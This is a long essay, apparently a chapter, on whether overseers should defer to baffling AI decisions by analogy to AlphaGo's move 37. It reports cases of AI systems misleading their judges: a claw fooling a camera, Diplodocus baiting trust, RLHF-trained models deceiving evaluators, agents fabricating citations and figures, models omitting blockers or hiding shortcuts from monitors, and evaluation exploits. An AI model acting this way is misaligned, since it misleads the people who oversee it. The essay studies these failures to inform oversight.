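### Proofs that a computer can check

The precedent extends best to mathematics. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its step-by-step proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a step came from insight, a lucky guess or a system with bad intentions.

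Passing a proof checker is a stricter test than winning at Go, because AlphaGo could make a bad move and still win, whereas the checker rejects a proof with even one invalid step. An overseer also doesn't need to know the system's objective, provided the system can't tamper with the checker, as FunSearch did with its answer check.

AI systems have now used this kind of test on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The construction might well baffle people at first, but they can use Lean to check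 the proof rather than presume that it works.

But the checker certifies only the theorem as stated. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Terence Tao reported on a proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, made with heavy help from AI, of the same kind of blowup with no outside force. Someone who hears only that a computer has checked a proof of "Navier–Stokes blowup" can't tell whether the theorem assumes an outside force, so a mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. These are normally far shorter than the proof.

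The checker also doesn't show that a step was a good idea. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The long version was just as valid, but more than 99% of its length was unnecessary. A reader who assumed that a baffling passage in it had a deep hidden reason would often have been wrong, even though every line was correct.

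### Verified results that nobody understands

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Anthropic's model Fable helped to find it. Anyone with the right training can verify the counterexample with a brief calculation, but Tao said that, presented this way, it looks like a "massive miracle". He wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself.

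Tao has also described a wider pattern in which some people who get results by prompting an AI can't answer questions about them or give talks on them, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers enter the field. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless explicit knowledge". People can check these results, but find it hard to teach them, extend them or judge their importance when nobody understands them. The remedy they propose includes a type of computer memory that they developed, and two of them work for the company that sells a version of it. Their account of the problem doesn't depend on that product, though, and it fits Tao's observations.

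Chuma and his coauthors also connect it with an old dispute about whether solving problems requires knowledge that people can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought it did, because even seeing a good problem takes some unspoken sense of what might solve it. In 1976 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied that solving a problem requires only a way to generate candidates and a way to test whether one is a solution. Chuma and his coauthors think that systems from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, show that Simon was right. But a large set of learned numbers guides the search in these systems, and nobody can state the reasons those numbers contain.

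An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can accept a proof she doesn't understand if a proof checker has approved it. She would need to understand more if she wanted to adapt the result to a different problem, because the checker's approval would not apply there.

### Designs that people can calculate or build

One of the best parallels to move 37 outside games comes from physics. Mario Krenn, then a physicist in Vienna, wrote a program that combined optical parts such as crystals and mirrors and calculated the state of light each arrangement would produce. One design appeared to create a form of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, that the physicists thought such a setup couldn't produce. Krenn first thought the program had a bug.

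Dharna and colleagues cite a physics design proposed by an AI, which people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The design arranged the paths of the light so that nobody could tell, even in principle, which crystal had produced a pair of photons. This generalized an idea from experiments in the early 1990s, and once physicists understood it, they could use it in new designs.

There was a good reason, which experts had missed, for the choice Krenn's program made, but Krenn didn't have to assume the reason existed. He could work through the calculation by hand using a theory physicists already trusted, and a laboratory could then build the apparatus. A wrong answer would have wasted some time and a few optical parts.

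Computer chips ought to be nearly as easy to check, but one dispute over them lasted years. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in Nature. Their system decided where on a chip to put large blocks such as memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as human ones in power use, performance and area. Some of the layouts looked oddly scattered compared with the orderly ones engineers usually make.

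A team at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip-design expert Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method as well as it could and reported in 2023 that commercial software and a much older optimization technique often did better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Google had used the system's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. Nature had put a warning on the original paper in 2023 but let the paper stand after a review.

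Google's objections are serious, because a learning system with too little training may perform badly for that reason alone. The chips in Google's data centers show that the layouts work, but not that they are better than what engineers or rival software would have produced for the same blocks. To settle that, outsiders would need Google's confidential designs so that they could run every method on them with equal effort. The comparison was therefore possible in principle, but mostly for Google.

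### From drug trials to strategy

People can sensibly act on something they don't understand if they have tested it well, as they do in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A modern trial can establish that a drug works without explaining why, because researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or something else. Nobody can see how a particular patient would have done without the drug, but the comparison group shows how similar patients did on average.

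Testing a new drug in a clinical trial takes years and many patients, and the trial can miss harms that are rare, slow to appear or outside what the researchers measure. But if an AI proposed a molecule for reasons nobody understood, a hospital could wait for the trial results instead of guessing at those reasons.

A company can't run a randomized trial to find out whether a giant acquisition is a good choice. Liberty points out that even after five years the outcome may mislead, since a deal may have "worked despite being a bad decision" or failed despite being a good one. Governments face a similar problem with wars and alliances, and the people who judge those decisions often disagree about what would have counted as success.

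A company can sometimes check part of a strategy sooner by asking its adviser for testable predictions, such as the price of a chip next year. But a correct forecast doesn't establish that the whole strategy is good.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. One likely reason for the chasm is that developers can train a system on thousands of automatically checked answers in mathematics or programming, but have nothing comparable for corporate strategy. If they are right, a system's proofs and game results are poor evidence of the quality of its strategic advice. The chasm is hard to measure, though, because nobody has a good way to grade performance on open-ended tasks.

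### Verdicts that come too late

A reliable check on a decision is of limited use if the result comes after the damage is done. Suppose an AI adviser recommends one large, irreversible investment every quarter, and each takes five years to judge. By the time the first result comes in, the company will have made 20 of them. If each carried a 1% risk of ruining the company, the chance of ruin over those five years would be about 18%.

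A system with a 55% success rate still fails about 350 times in the 780 trials needed to distinguish it from a coin toss. KataGo can lose 350 games in an afternoon without hurting anyone, but no company could survive 350 failed acquisitions, and no army could try 350 losing plans to learn whether its adviser was slightly better than its officers.

Drug developers limit this problem by starting with small groups and letting independent monitors recommend stopping a trial early if patients are harmed. A company can do something similar when a choice comes in stages, for example by signing a two-year chip contract before committing to ten years. Simpson's commander has less opportunity to do this. She could send a scout ahead of the tank, but once the tank is under fire in the town, it will be too late to save its crew by discovering that the plan was a blunder.

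## Why the system must gain nothing by misleading its judge

Simpson's commander has to decide about the tank before anyone knows how the plan will turn out, so she can judge only how the plan looks and how good the explanation sounds. Developers face a similar problem when they train a system for work whose results come late or never. They can ask people which advice seems better and reward the system for producing more of it. But then the system gains from anything that makes its advice seem better, including misleading the people who judge it.

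### The judge in Seoul

AlphaGo's move 37 may have worked partly by unsettling its opponent, Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go, not Lee, determined who had won, and neither player could change the result by persuasion.

The expert commentators took move 37 for a mistake, but their opinion had no influence on the result or on AlphaGo's training. AlphaGo therefore had nothing to gain from their approval. Even the policy network, which imitated people, learned which moves they play rather than which moves impress them.

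Confusing an opponent helps more in poker. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, who led the work on the poker program Libratus. With $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A player with the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes, wondering whether the program had the best one or was bluffing. Brown took the experts' struggles as a sign that Libratus was playing well. But it was misleading its opponents, and the cards still decided who won the chips.

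The person overseeing an AI adviser is supposed to benefit from its choices, but she may also score them. If she misjudges a choice, her score is wrong too.

### Two ways to win approval

Suppose developers reward a system whenever a human judge approves its answer. Its average reward is then:

*approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b*

Here p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the judge approves, and b is the share of wrong answers that she approves. In Go, the rules count every win and never count a loss as a win, so a is 1, b is 0, and the system can get more reward only by winning more often.

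A human judge sometimes rejects right answers and approves wrong ones. In this invented example, she approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the system starts out right half the time. The table compares two ways training could improve the system's score.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
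| More often right | 60% | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| More convincing when wrong | 50% | 50% | 65% | 62% |

The more convincing system gets slightly more reward than the more accurate one, although its approved answers are less likely to be right than they were before training. In practice, whether training makes a system more convincing or more accurate depends on which is easier to learn.

The harder the questions are for the judge, the less she rewards the system for being right. If she approves 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the approval rate stays at 60% however often the system is right. Baffling choices are close to this case. The judge can see no good reason for them, so if she approves them, she must be relying on something else, such as the system's reputation or a confident explanation. The system may still apply skills it learned on questions she could check, but her approval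 no longer rewards it for doing so.

### A claw in front of a camera

The simplest known case is from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether a program could learn a task from human judgments alone. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The program began by moving the hand at random. From time to time, a person watched two video clips of its behavior and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the program learned to act more like the clips people picked.

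The people judging the program saw the scene from only one angle. Dharna and colleagues recount that the program learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding it. This was easier than learning to grasp, and it earned the same approval. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

The claw, unlike the CoastRunners boat, fooled the people watching it, and their judgment was the reward. Human checking did not help because the program had learned what the people checking could not see.

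The claw's behavior made sense to the judges watching through the camera. Someone standing to one side would have found it very odd, because they would have seen the claw hovering near an object and holding nothing. If they had also known how highly people rated the program, they might have presumed that it had a good reason, when in fact the rating and the odd behavior had the same cause.

### Friendly moves in Diplomacy

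Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. Players form alliances to gain territory, but the rules don't make them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced two programs that play it. Diplodocus played a version without talking, and Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described to Dharna and colleagues a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, though this support had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read these orders as a message, "I want to work with you." He began to cooperate and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately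 launched a crippling attack.

Like the experts watching move 37, Zijlstra saw moves with no tactical point and looked for a hidden reason. He found a sensible one, because players in this version of the game do use tactically pointless moves as signals. If the moves had a purpose, it was to win his trust, and they worked only because he interpreted them favorably.

This is one game, told from memory by the player who lost out. It doesn't show that Diplodocus was planning the attack when it made the friendly moves, since it could have decided to attack only once he gave it an opening. Betrayal is also common in Diplomacy, so the attack wasn't improper. But even in a board game with fixed rules, a strange move can be bait if the game depends on trust.

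Another of its strategies, unlike move 37, depended on what people believed. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus opened by building mostly fleets, which left its border with France weak. Zijlstra calls this extremely unintuitive and extremely effective. France could have attacked, but most players didn't because they thought a Germany full of ships was no threat to them. If they had thought otherwise, the opening could have been a disaster.

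Cicero's developers tried to keep it honest by making its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. When it planned to betray a player, it generated messages that admitted this. A filter rejected those messages because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, so the other player heard nothing.

After a move an ally would dislike, Cicero often opened the next round with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time." Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. The ally would often accept the move as an understandable mistake and keep cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't use the excuse repeatedly on the same person.

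Cicero made a bad move and then gave its ally an innocent explanation, which was effective because it was so ordinary. The developers' rule covered only statements about the future, so it didn't apply to this excuse about the past.

### Taking chess advice from liars

Diplomacy players know that their allies want to win, but an overseer takes advice from a system that is supposed to be on her side. In 2023 users of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, devised a game based on this situation. *Deception chess*, a recruiting post by LordWilmgaddark on a chess site, explained that an inexperienced player would face a medium-strength engine while three stronger players advised him, two of whom would be trying to make him lose. The game was an analogy for someone doing AI research with help from an AI that might be malicious.

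*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which the player, Alex A, faced the engine Komodo 12. Another person randomly assigned the three advisers their roles and told them in private, so Alex knew that one adviser was honest but not which one.

The player can't rely on the majority, because the two liars can agree on the same bad move and outvote the honest adviser. He can't judge the moves himself either, since he needs advice because the advisers see more than he does. He is left with their explanations, but strong players tend to justify a move with concrete sequences of replies. These may mean nothing to a beginner, so an honest explanation can be as hard to follow as a false one.

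The liars also have an advantage because one blunder is often enough to lose a chess game, so they can give good advice most of the time and need to succeed only once. If the player sees through nine lies out of ten, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one of ten lies works.

Games between volunteers can't show how often liars would succeed, especially when the organizers struggled to find people who were free at the same time. To measure the effect of lying, the organizers would also need games in which all three advisers were honest but differed in skill. A weak player might choose badly in those games too, perhaps by siding with the weakest adviser because that adviser thinks most like him. Some of the honest adviser's trouble may also come from practical problems, such as the time needed to explain chess notation.

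Alex still had an advantage over Simpson's commander, because he knew that two of his advisers were liars and one was honest, and he could play them off against one another. The commander may have only one system and not know whether it has anything to gain by misleading her.

### Training on people's approval

The liars in these games were people who had agreed to lie, but a language model can learn to mislead people without being asked to. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers use its predictions as the reward.

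*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training models with human feedback affects people's ability to spot the models' mistakes. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct, which the researchers already knew.

RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. This rate is b in the formula for approval. The models now supported some wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read.

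A second experiment shows that the reward was responsible. This time, the researchers rewarded a model only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. The models were then right more often, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not improved them, and people tended to answer that they were unsure. On the programs, people became more confident and better at judging when confidence was justified.

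The models trained on correctness were in roughly AlphaGo's position. They had improved at the task without learning to make their answers look good, and people sometimes failed to recognize a right answer.

This gives the precedent some support. If training on approval produces persuasive answers, an answer that persuades nobody might come from a system whose only goal is to be right. And if a system trained on approval makes a choice that loses it approval, perhaps it had an unusually strong reason, much as people tend to believe a salesman who advises them not to buy. But such a system also makes ordinary errors that lose it approval, and those persuade nobody either. The argument also works only while baffling choices lose approval, and they would stop doing so if overseers began to presume that such choices have hidden reasons.

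The models in this experiment are small and old, and the evaluators had only a few minutes. More time would have helped them, but an overseer who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day may not have even three minutes for each.

Newer models can write out their reasoning at length before answering, which gives a judge more to inspect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested whether this reasoning is the real basis for the answers by asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must have been a rationalization for an answer the model had reached in some other way.

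This happened in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 7% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5. It was much rarer in the stronger models of the time, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. The trend was encouraging, but contradictions are easy to find in simple comparisons like these. On hard mathematics problems, the researchers also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer look rigorously proved. A proof checker would reject such a step, but no similar program exists for checking a business plan.

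### What recent models leave out of their reports

By 2026 models were doing long tasks on their own, and people often saw only the final report. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an incident OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent had to find the names of lakes larger than five million square meters and cite a web source for its answer. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

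The answer was right, so it would have passed a test of correctness alone. But the citation was meant to let a person check the answer without relying on the agent, and this one led back to the agent. In another of these incidents, a model could not find some earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. A reader who didn't follow the links would have found both reports equally well supported.

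In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of "how it communicates back to the user" about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said there is a trade-off between this and staying within the scope of a task. A more persistent model may do more of what people want, but it also has more actions to report honestly.

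Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has a milder version of the same fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

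An omission like this could make a choice baffling. Suppose the adviser that recommends paying double for chips could not open the file of next year's supply forecasts and guessed instead. If the adviser reported this, the directors would immediately understand the strange recommendation and reject it. If it didn't, they would see a confident recommendation that nobody can explain, and the precedent of superhuman game moves would make it easier to imagine a deeper reason.

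Developers can penalize a model for misbehaving, but the penalty has to apply to the behavior itself. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

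Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the training was working very well. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it, and it evidently learned to leave a good deal of its shortcut-taking unwritten. This was an accident in one training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the mechanism is the same as in the approval formula, with an automatic penalty in place of the human judge.

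Google cites the run to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that Google avoids training directly against its monitors, the programs that watch for misbehavior. This preserves the reasoning as a source of evidence, but only if other pressures don't also lead the model to leave misbehavior out of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The second finding makes the first a little harder to confirm.

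### Intent to deceive and selection for what passes

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The word "deception" suggests that a model intended to give people a false belief. Some systems may intend this, but everything that critics of the game precedent need for their argument could also happen without intent.

A moth with spots that look like eyes scares off birds without knowing anything about birds. The spots became common because moths that had them survived more often. Training can work the same way, by keeping whatever passes review, whether or not anything in the system represents the reviewer. The claw program got more reward for some positions than for others, and had no information about cameras or people's eyesight.

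Concealment that arises like this can be elaborate. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image program trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the photographs from the maps. A simple map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the program hid the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. In one case, it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map had looked plain gray. Training had rewarded maps that looked like maps and photographs that came back intact, and hiding the detail achieved both.

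Intent to mislead is more plausible in some recent language models. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently omitted or played down cheating in its summaries for users, even though its reasoning described the same strategies as cheating. That looks much more like a lie than the claw did. It still doesn't prove intent, since a model could learn to omit cheating because summaries that admitted it had scored worse.

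Zvi quotes a remark from Gemini 4 Argon that is also hard to classify. The model was considering cheating by hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. It wrote that if it did so, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and told itself not to. This is the right decision, but the stated reason is about being caught, so it would not apply if the model expected nobody to find out.

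An overseer can judge how much the precedent from games is worth without settling what a system intends. The argument for deferring to a baffling choice depends on a record showing that the system is better than its overseers at the task (premise 4). If training has selected for whatever passes review, a record of approvals doesn't show that. In the table above, the more convincing system is wrong half the time, but its approval rate is 65%, compared with 64% for the more accurate system. An overseer who chose between them by approval rate would pick the less accurate one.

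If the system intends to deceive, even an accurate record may not help. Diplodocus had a good record as an ally until it attacked, and its friendly behavior made the attack possible. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate from a record how good the next choice is only if that choice resembles the earlier ones. A system that decides when to stop cooperating can make sure its next choice is different. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a system to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that from the outside he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more effective.

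The distinction matters more when people try to fix the problem. Better depth cues were enough to fix the claw's behavior because the program could not anticipate them, though it might have found another blind spot with more training. A system that intends to deceive might notice the new check and behave well only while the check is in place.

This makes even very good results hard to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI then trained two models to read and reason about rules against such behavior before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

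That large improvement suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. But a few serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognizing tests. If so, some of the improvement would disappear when the models did not recognize a test.

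## How the precedent could protect misaligned behavior

If a bad choice slips past a developer's tests, someone who sees it may still object that it looks wrong. Others can reply, "It may be another move 37," and that reply works just as well if the choice is *misaligned behavior*, meaning behavior that serves an objective that the people responsible for the system did not intend.

There appears to be no documented case outside games of an overseer letting harmful AI behavior through because someone cited move 37, so the danger is mostly a prediction. Parts of it are better documented. People have excused game programs' errors as deep play, a company has published exploits as record speedups, and experiments have found that people often accept wrong answers from AI when they can't check them.

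### An overseer drops her doubt

The simplest case involves no dishonesty. A director thinks paying double for a ten-year supply of chips is a waste of money. Then she remembers that the experts in Seoul thought move 37 looked like a mistake, and she lets the purchase go through.

By approving the purchase, she avoids an argument and avoids becoming known as the person who vetoed a brilliant decision. If the purchase fails, she can point out that nobody else understood it either.

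She could test her reasoning by reversing the recommendation. If the adviser had baffled her by telling the company to sell all its chips, move 37 would have been an equally good reason to agree, so it can't help her decide whether to buy or sell. The adviser's record on comparable purchases, if it had one, would be a better reason.

Even a real track record can mislead a doctor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that its model's advice was good overall but worse in complex cases. Physicians often do badly in those cases too, so this isn't a reason to ignore the model. But doctors are probably most often baffled in complex cases, and there the overall record makes the advice look better than it is.

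Philosophers distinguish two ways of deferring to an authority. In the stricter one, called the "pre-emption thesis", the authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence (discussed in Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, 2026). *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be one reason among others. A company director who takes the second approach can trust an AI adviser a good deal and still have her doubts recorded in the minutes. The company can then count how often such doubts turn out to be right.

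### A developer excuses a fault

Developers have more to gain from the excuse, because they can lose customers by admitting a fault. But the known examples in chess and Go come from onlookers such as Hyatt and Blay. Deep Blue's engineers, who had a reputation to protect, treated strange moves as possible bugs.

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI fooled itself in a related way. It announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to turn ordinary AI code into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system then revises the kernels repeatedly to make them faster. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI programming.

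Outsiders ran the kernels. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in the code. Within days Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let it avoid the check for correct answers, so a program could be very fast without being right.

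In a longer statement, copied on the page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologized to its readers. It had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper. Not all the results were bogus, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) still called some of them impressive.

Saying that its critics didn't understand the kernels would not have helped Sakana, because anyone with a suitable chip could time a kernel and compare its answers with those of the original code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar check on a large scale. AI agents improve code against an easily computed measure of performance, while a set of real tasks is held back. If an improvement disappears on the real tasks, the agent was gaming the measure.

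People often can't rerun a situation to test an AI's strategic advice. The AI's operator could say that a bad year was part of a plan nobody could understand yet, and might keep the contract for several more years. Reviewers could still find some faults in the system's logs, such as a file it never managed to open.

### Executives use the AI as cover

Liberty remarks that companies often hire consultants as cover for what the executives already wanted to do. An AI can provide that cover faster and for less money, and it will argue that a terrible acquisition is visionary if asked in the right way. This is Liberty's guess about how people will behave, but a plausible one.

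Suppose some executives want an acquisition because it would give them a bigger company to run. They tell the board that the AI recommends it. If the directors find the case weak, the executives reply that the best decisions of such systems often look weak at first. If the recommendation had come from a consultant, they would have had to explain why the case was weak, but the precedent of superhuman game moves lets them present the weakness as a point in the recommendation's favor.

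The AI may be doing exactly what the executives asked, but the acquisition serves their objective and not the company's. The board could detect this more easily from a full record of what they asked than from the recommendation. If the AI favored the deal in 20% of runs (an invented figure), depending on wording and chance, executives who asked ten times would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one yes. The board would need to see all ten answers. It could also have someone with no stake in the deal ask the AI again and request the case against it.

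### A system claims that its reasons are beyond people

A system could also make the argument itself by telling its overseers that it has good reasons they couldn't follow. This might be true. AlphaGo's value network, for example, could not have explained its numbers in Go terms. But the same statement would also help a system get approval for a mistake, or for a choice that served some other objective.

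Overseers can test whether a system's claim to have reasons beyond human understanding is evidence that its choice is good. They would give it problems to which they know the answers, including some that it gets wrong, and record when it makes the claim. If it makes the claim for 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule the claim is no evidence that a choice is good.

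Written reasoning may make such claims easier to believe. Lack and colleagues argue that when a chatbot shows its reasoning step by step, people see something like a mind that has thought the matter through. If they also believe this mind is superior to their own, they have a motive to defer to it. The paper cites research in which an explanation raised people's trust in an AI even when its content was random.

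Lack and colleagues present an argument and did not run an experiment. They also claim that language models reproduce patterns without understanding them, which is harder to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but their point about users doesn't depend on that claim.

### Hidden reasons for lying

Philosophers of religion have noticed a difficulty with trusting an agent whose reasons nobody can see. Skeptical theists answer Rowe's argument about the burned fawn as Wykstra did, by saying that people shouldn't expect to see God's reasons. Wielenberg (2010) objects in *Sceptical theism and divine lies* that if God may have reasons beyond our understanding for letting a fawn burn, he may also have such reasons for lying to us.

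A lie can be kind, and in his notes Wielenberg cites the film *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father in a concentration camp tells his small son that it is all a game. A believer who can't rule out that God has a similar reason to lie can't know that something is true merely because God has said it. Skeptical theists therefore have to either accept doubt about God's word, which many of them would find unattractive, or give up their answer to Rowe. Wielenberg says the basic idea came from a remark he heard Rowe make.

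In *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, Segal replied that Wielenberg's argument about lies is less plausible than the skeptical theists' own argument, so they can keep theirs and reject his. *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) discusses another reply, in which McBrayer and Swenson say that God would tell the truth, other things being equal, and that skeptical theism only forbids judgments about what he would do all things considered.

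That may be so, but a believer considering a particular statement needs to know whether other things are equal in that case, and she has already said that she can't know this. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* (2014) examines both replies and develops two new arguments for Wielenberg's conclusion.

Suppose the director accepts that her AI adviser may have good reasons she can't see for recommending a purchase that looks ruinous. If it then tells her the purchase is safe, she has to allow that it may also have good reasons she can't see for lying. She has already set aside her own judgment, and she can't rely on the adviser's word either.

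McBrayer and Swenson's reply works better for AI than for God, because a company can measure how often a system tells the truth when someone is able to check, and a believer can't test God this way. Developers could also try to train a system never to deceive its overseers, whatever reasons it might have for doing so. If this worked, people could rely on the system's assurances even when nobody could follow its choices. But the evidence that it had worked would have to come from questions people can check, and a system might be honest only about those.

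### Why the excuse survives failure

If the company buys the chips and their price soars, the adviser's defenders will say it foresaw what nobody else did. If the price collapses, they can say the purchase is part of a longer plan, perhaps to drive a competitor out of the market.

AlphaZero's queen sacrifices could take many moves to produce an advantage, so a move that looks bad may be part of a long plan. In a game, that explanation can only last until the game ends. Anyone who thought AlphaGo's strange moves in game 4 were part of a deeper plan had to give up the idea when the program resigned. A company has no set end point, so people defending an AI adviser's strange decisions can always ask for another year.

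But a success is evidence of hidden reasons only if a failure would have been evidence against them. Suppose the director is 60% sure that there were good reasons for the purchase, and thinks the price is equally likely to rise or fall. If a rise would make her 80% sure, a fall has to bring her down to 40%, because the two must average out at the 60% she started with. If a fall would leave her at 60%, a rise must leave her there too.

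To make the claim testable, the adviser has to name in advance a result that would count against it. For example, the adviser could predict, with 80% confidence, that the market price of these chips will more than double within 18 months. Anyone could then check the price. The prediction also has to differ from what people would expect if the purchase were a mistake. Predicting that demand for chips will grow wouldn't help, because nearly everyone already expects that.

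A single forecast is weak evidence of whether an adviser's confidence is justified. If the adviser made 20 independent forecasts with 80% confidence, about 16 of them should come true. If only eight did, its confidence would be hard to defend, because an adviser whose confidence was justified would do that badly only about once in 10,000 times. People who say that a system's baffling choices are usually good would need a similar record. They would have to list the choices as they came up, predict what share would succeed by a certain date, and leave the failures on the list.

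### How leniency changes what gets through

A habit of accepting baffling choices can also change which choices people have to judge. In another invented example, reviewers at a large company block every proposal they recognize as harmful but pass the ones that baffle them, because those have usually turned out well. The company's AI makes 100 harmful proposals a year. The reviewers recognize 50 of them as harmful and are baffled by the other 50. They are also baffled by 200 sound proposals, so 80% of the baffling proposals they pass are sound.

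Now suppose that developers train the system on the reviewers' decisions, or that managers rework blocked proposals and resubmit them. Either practice selects for proposals that pass. Of the 50 harmful proposals that used to fail, 40 now reach reviewers in a form that nobody can understand.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals that reviewers block | 50 | 10 |
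| Harmful proposals that baffle them and pass | 50 | 90 |
| Sound proposals that baffle them and pass | 200 | 200 |
| Share of baffling proposals that are sound | 80% | 69% |
| Net result of passing baffling proposals | $50 million gain | $70 million loss |

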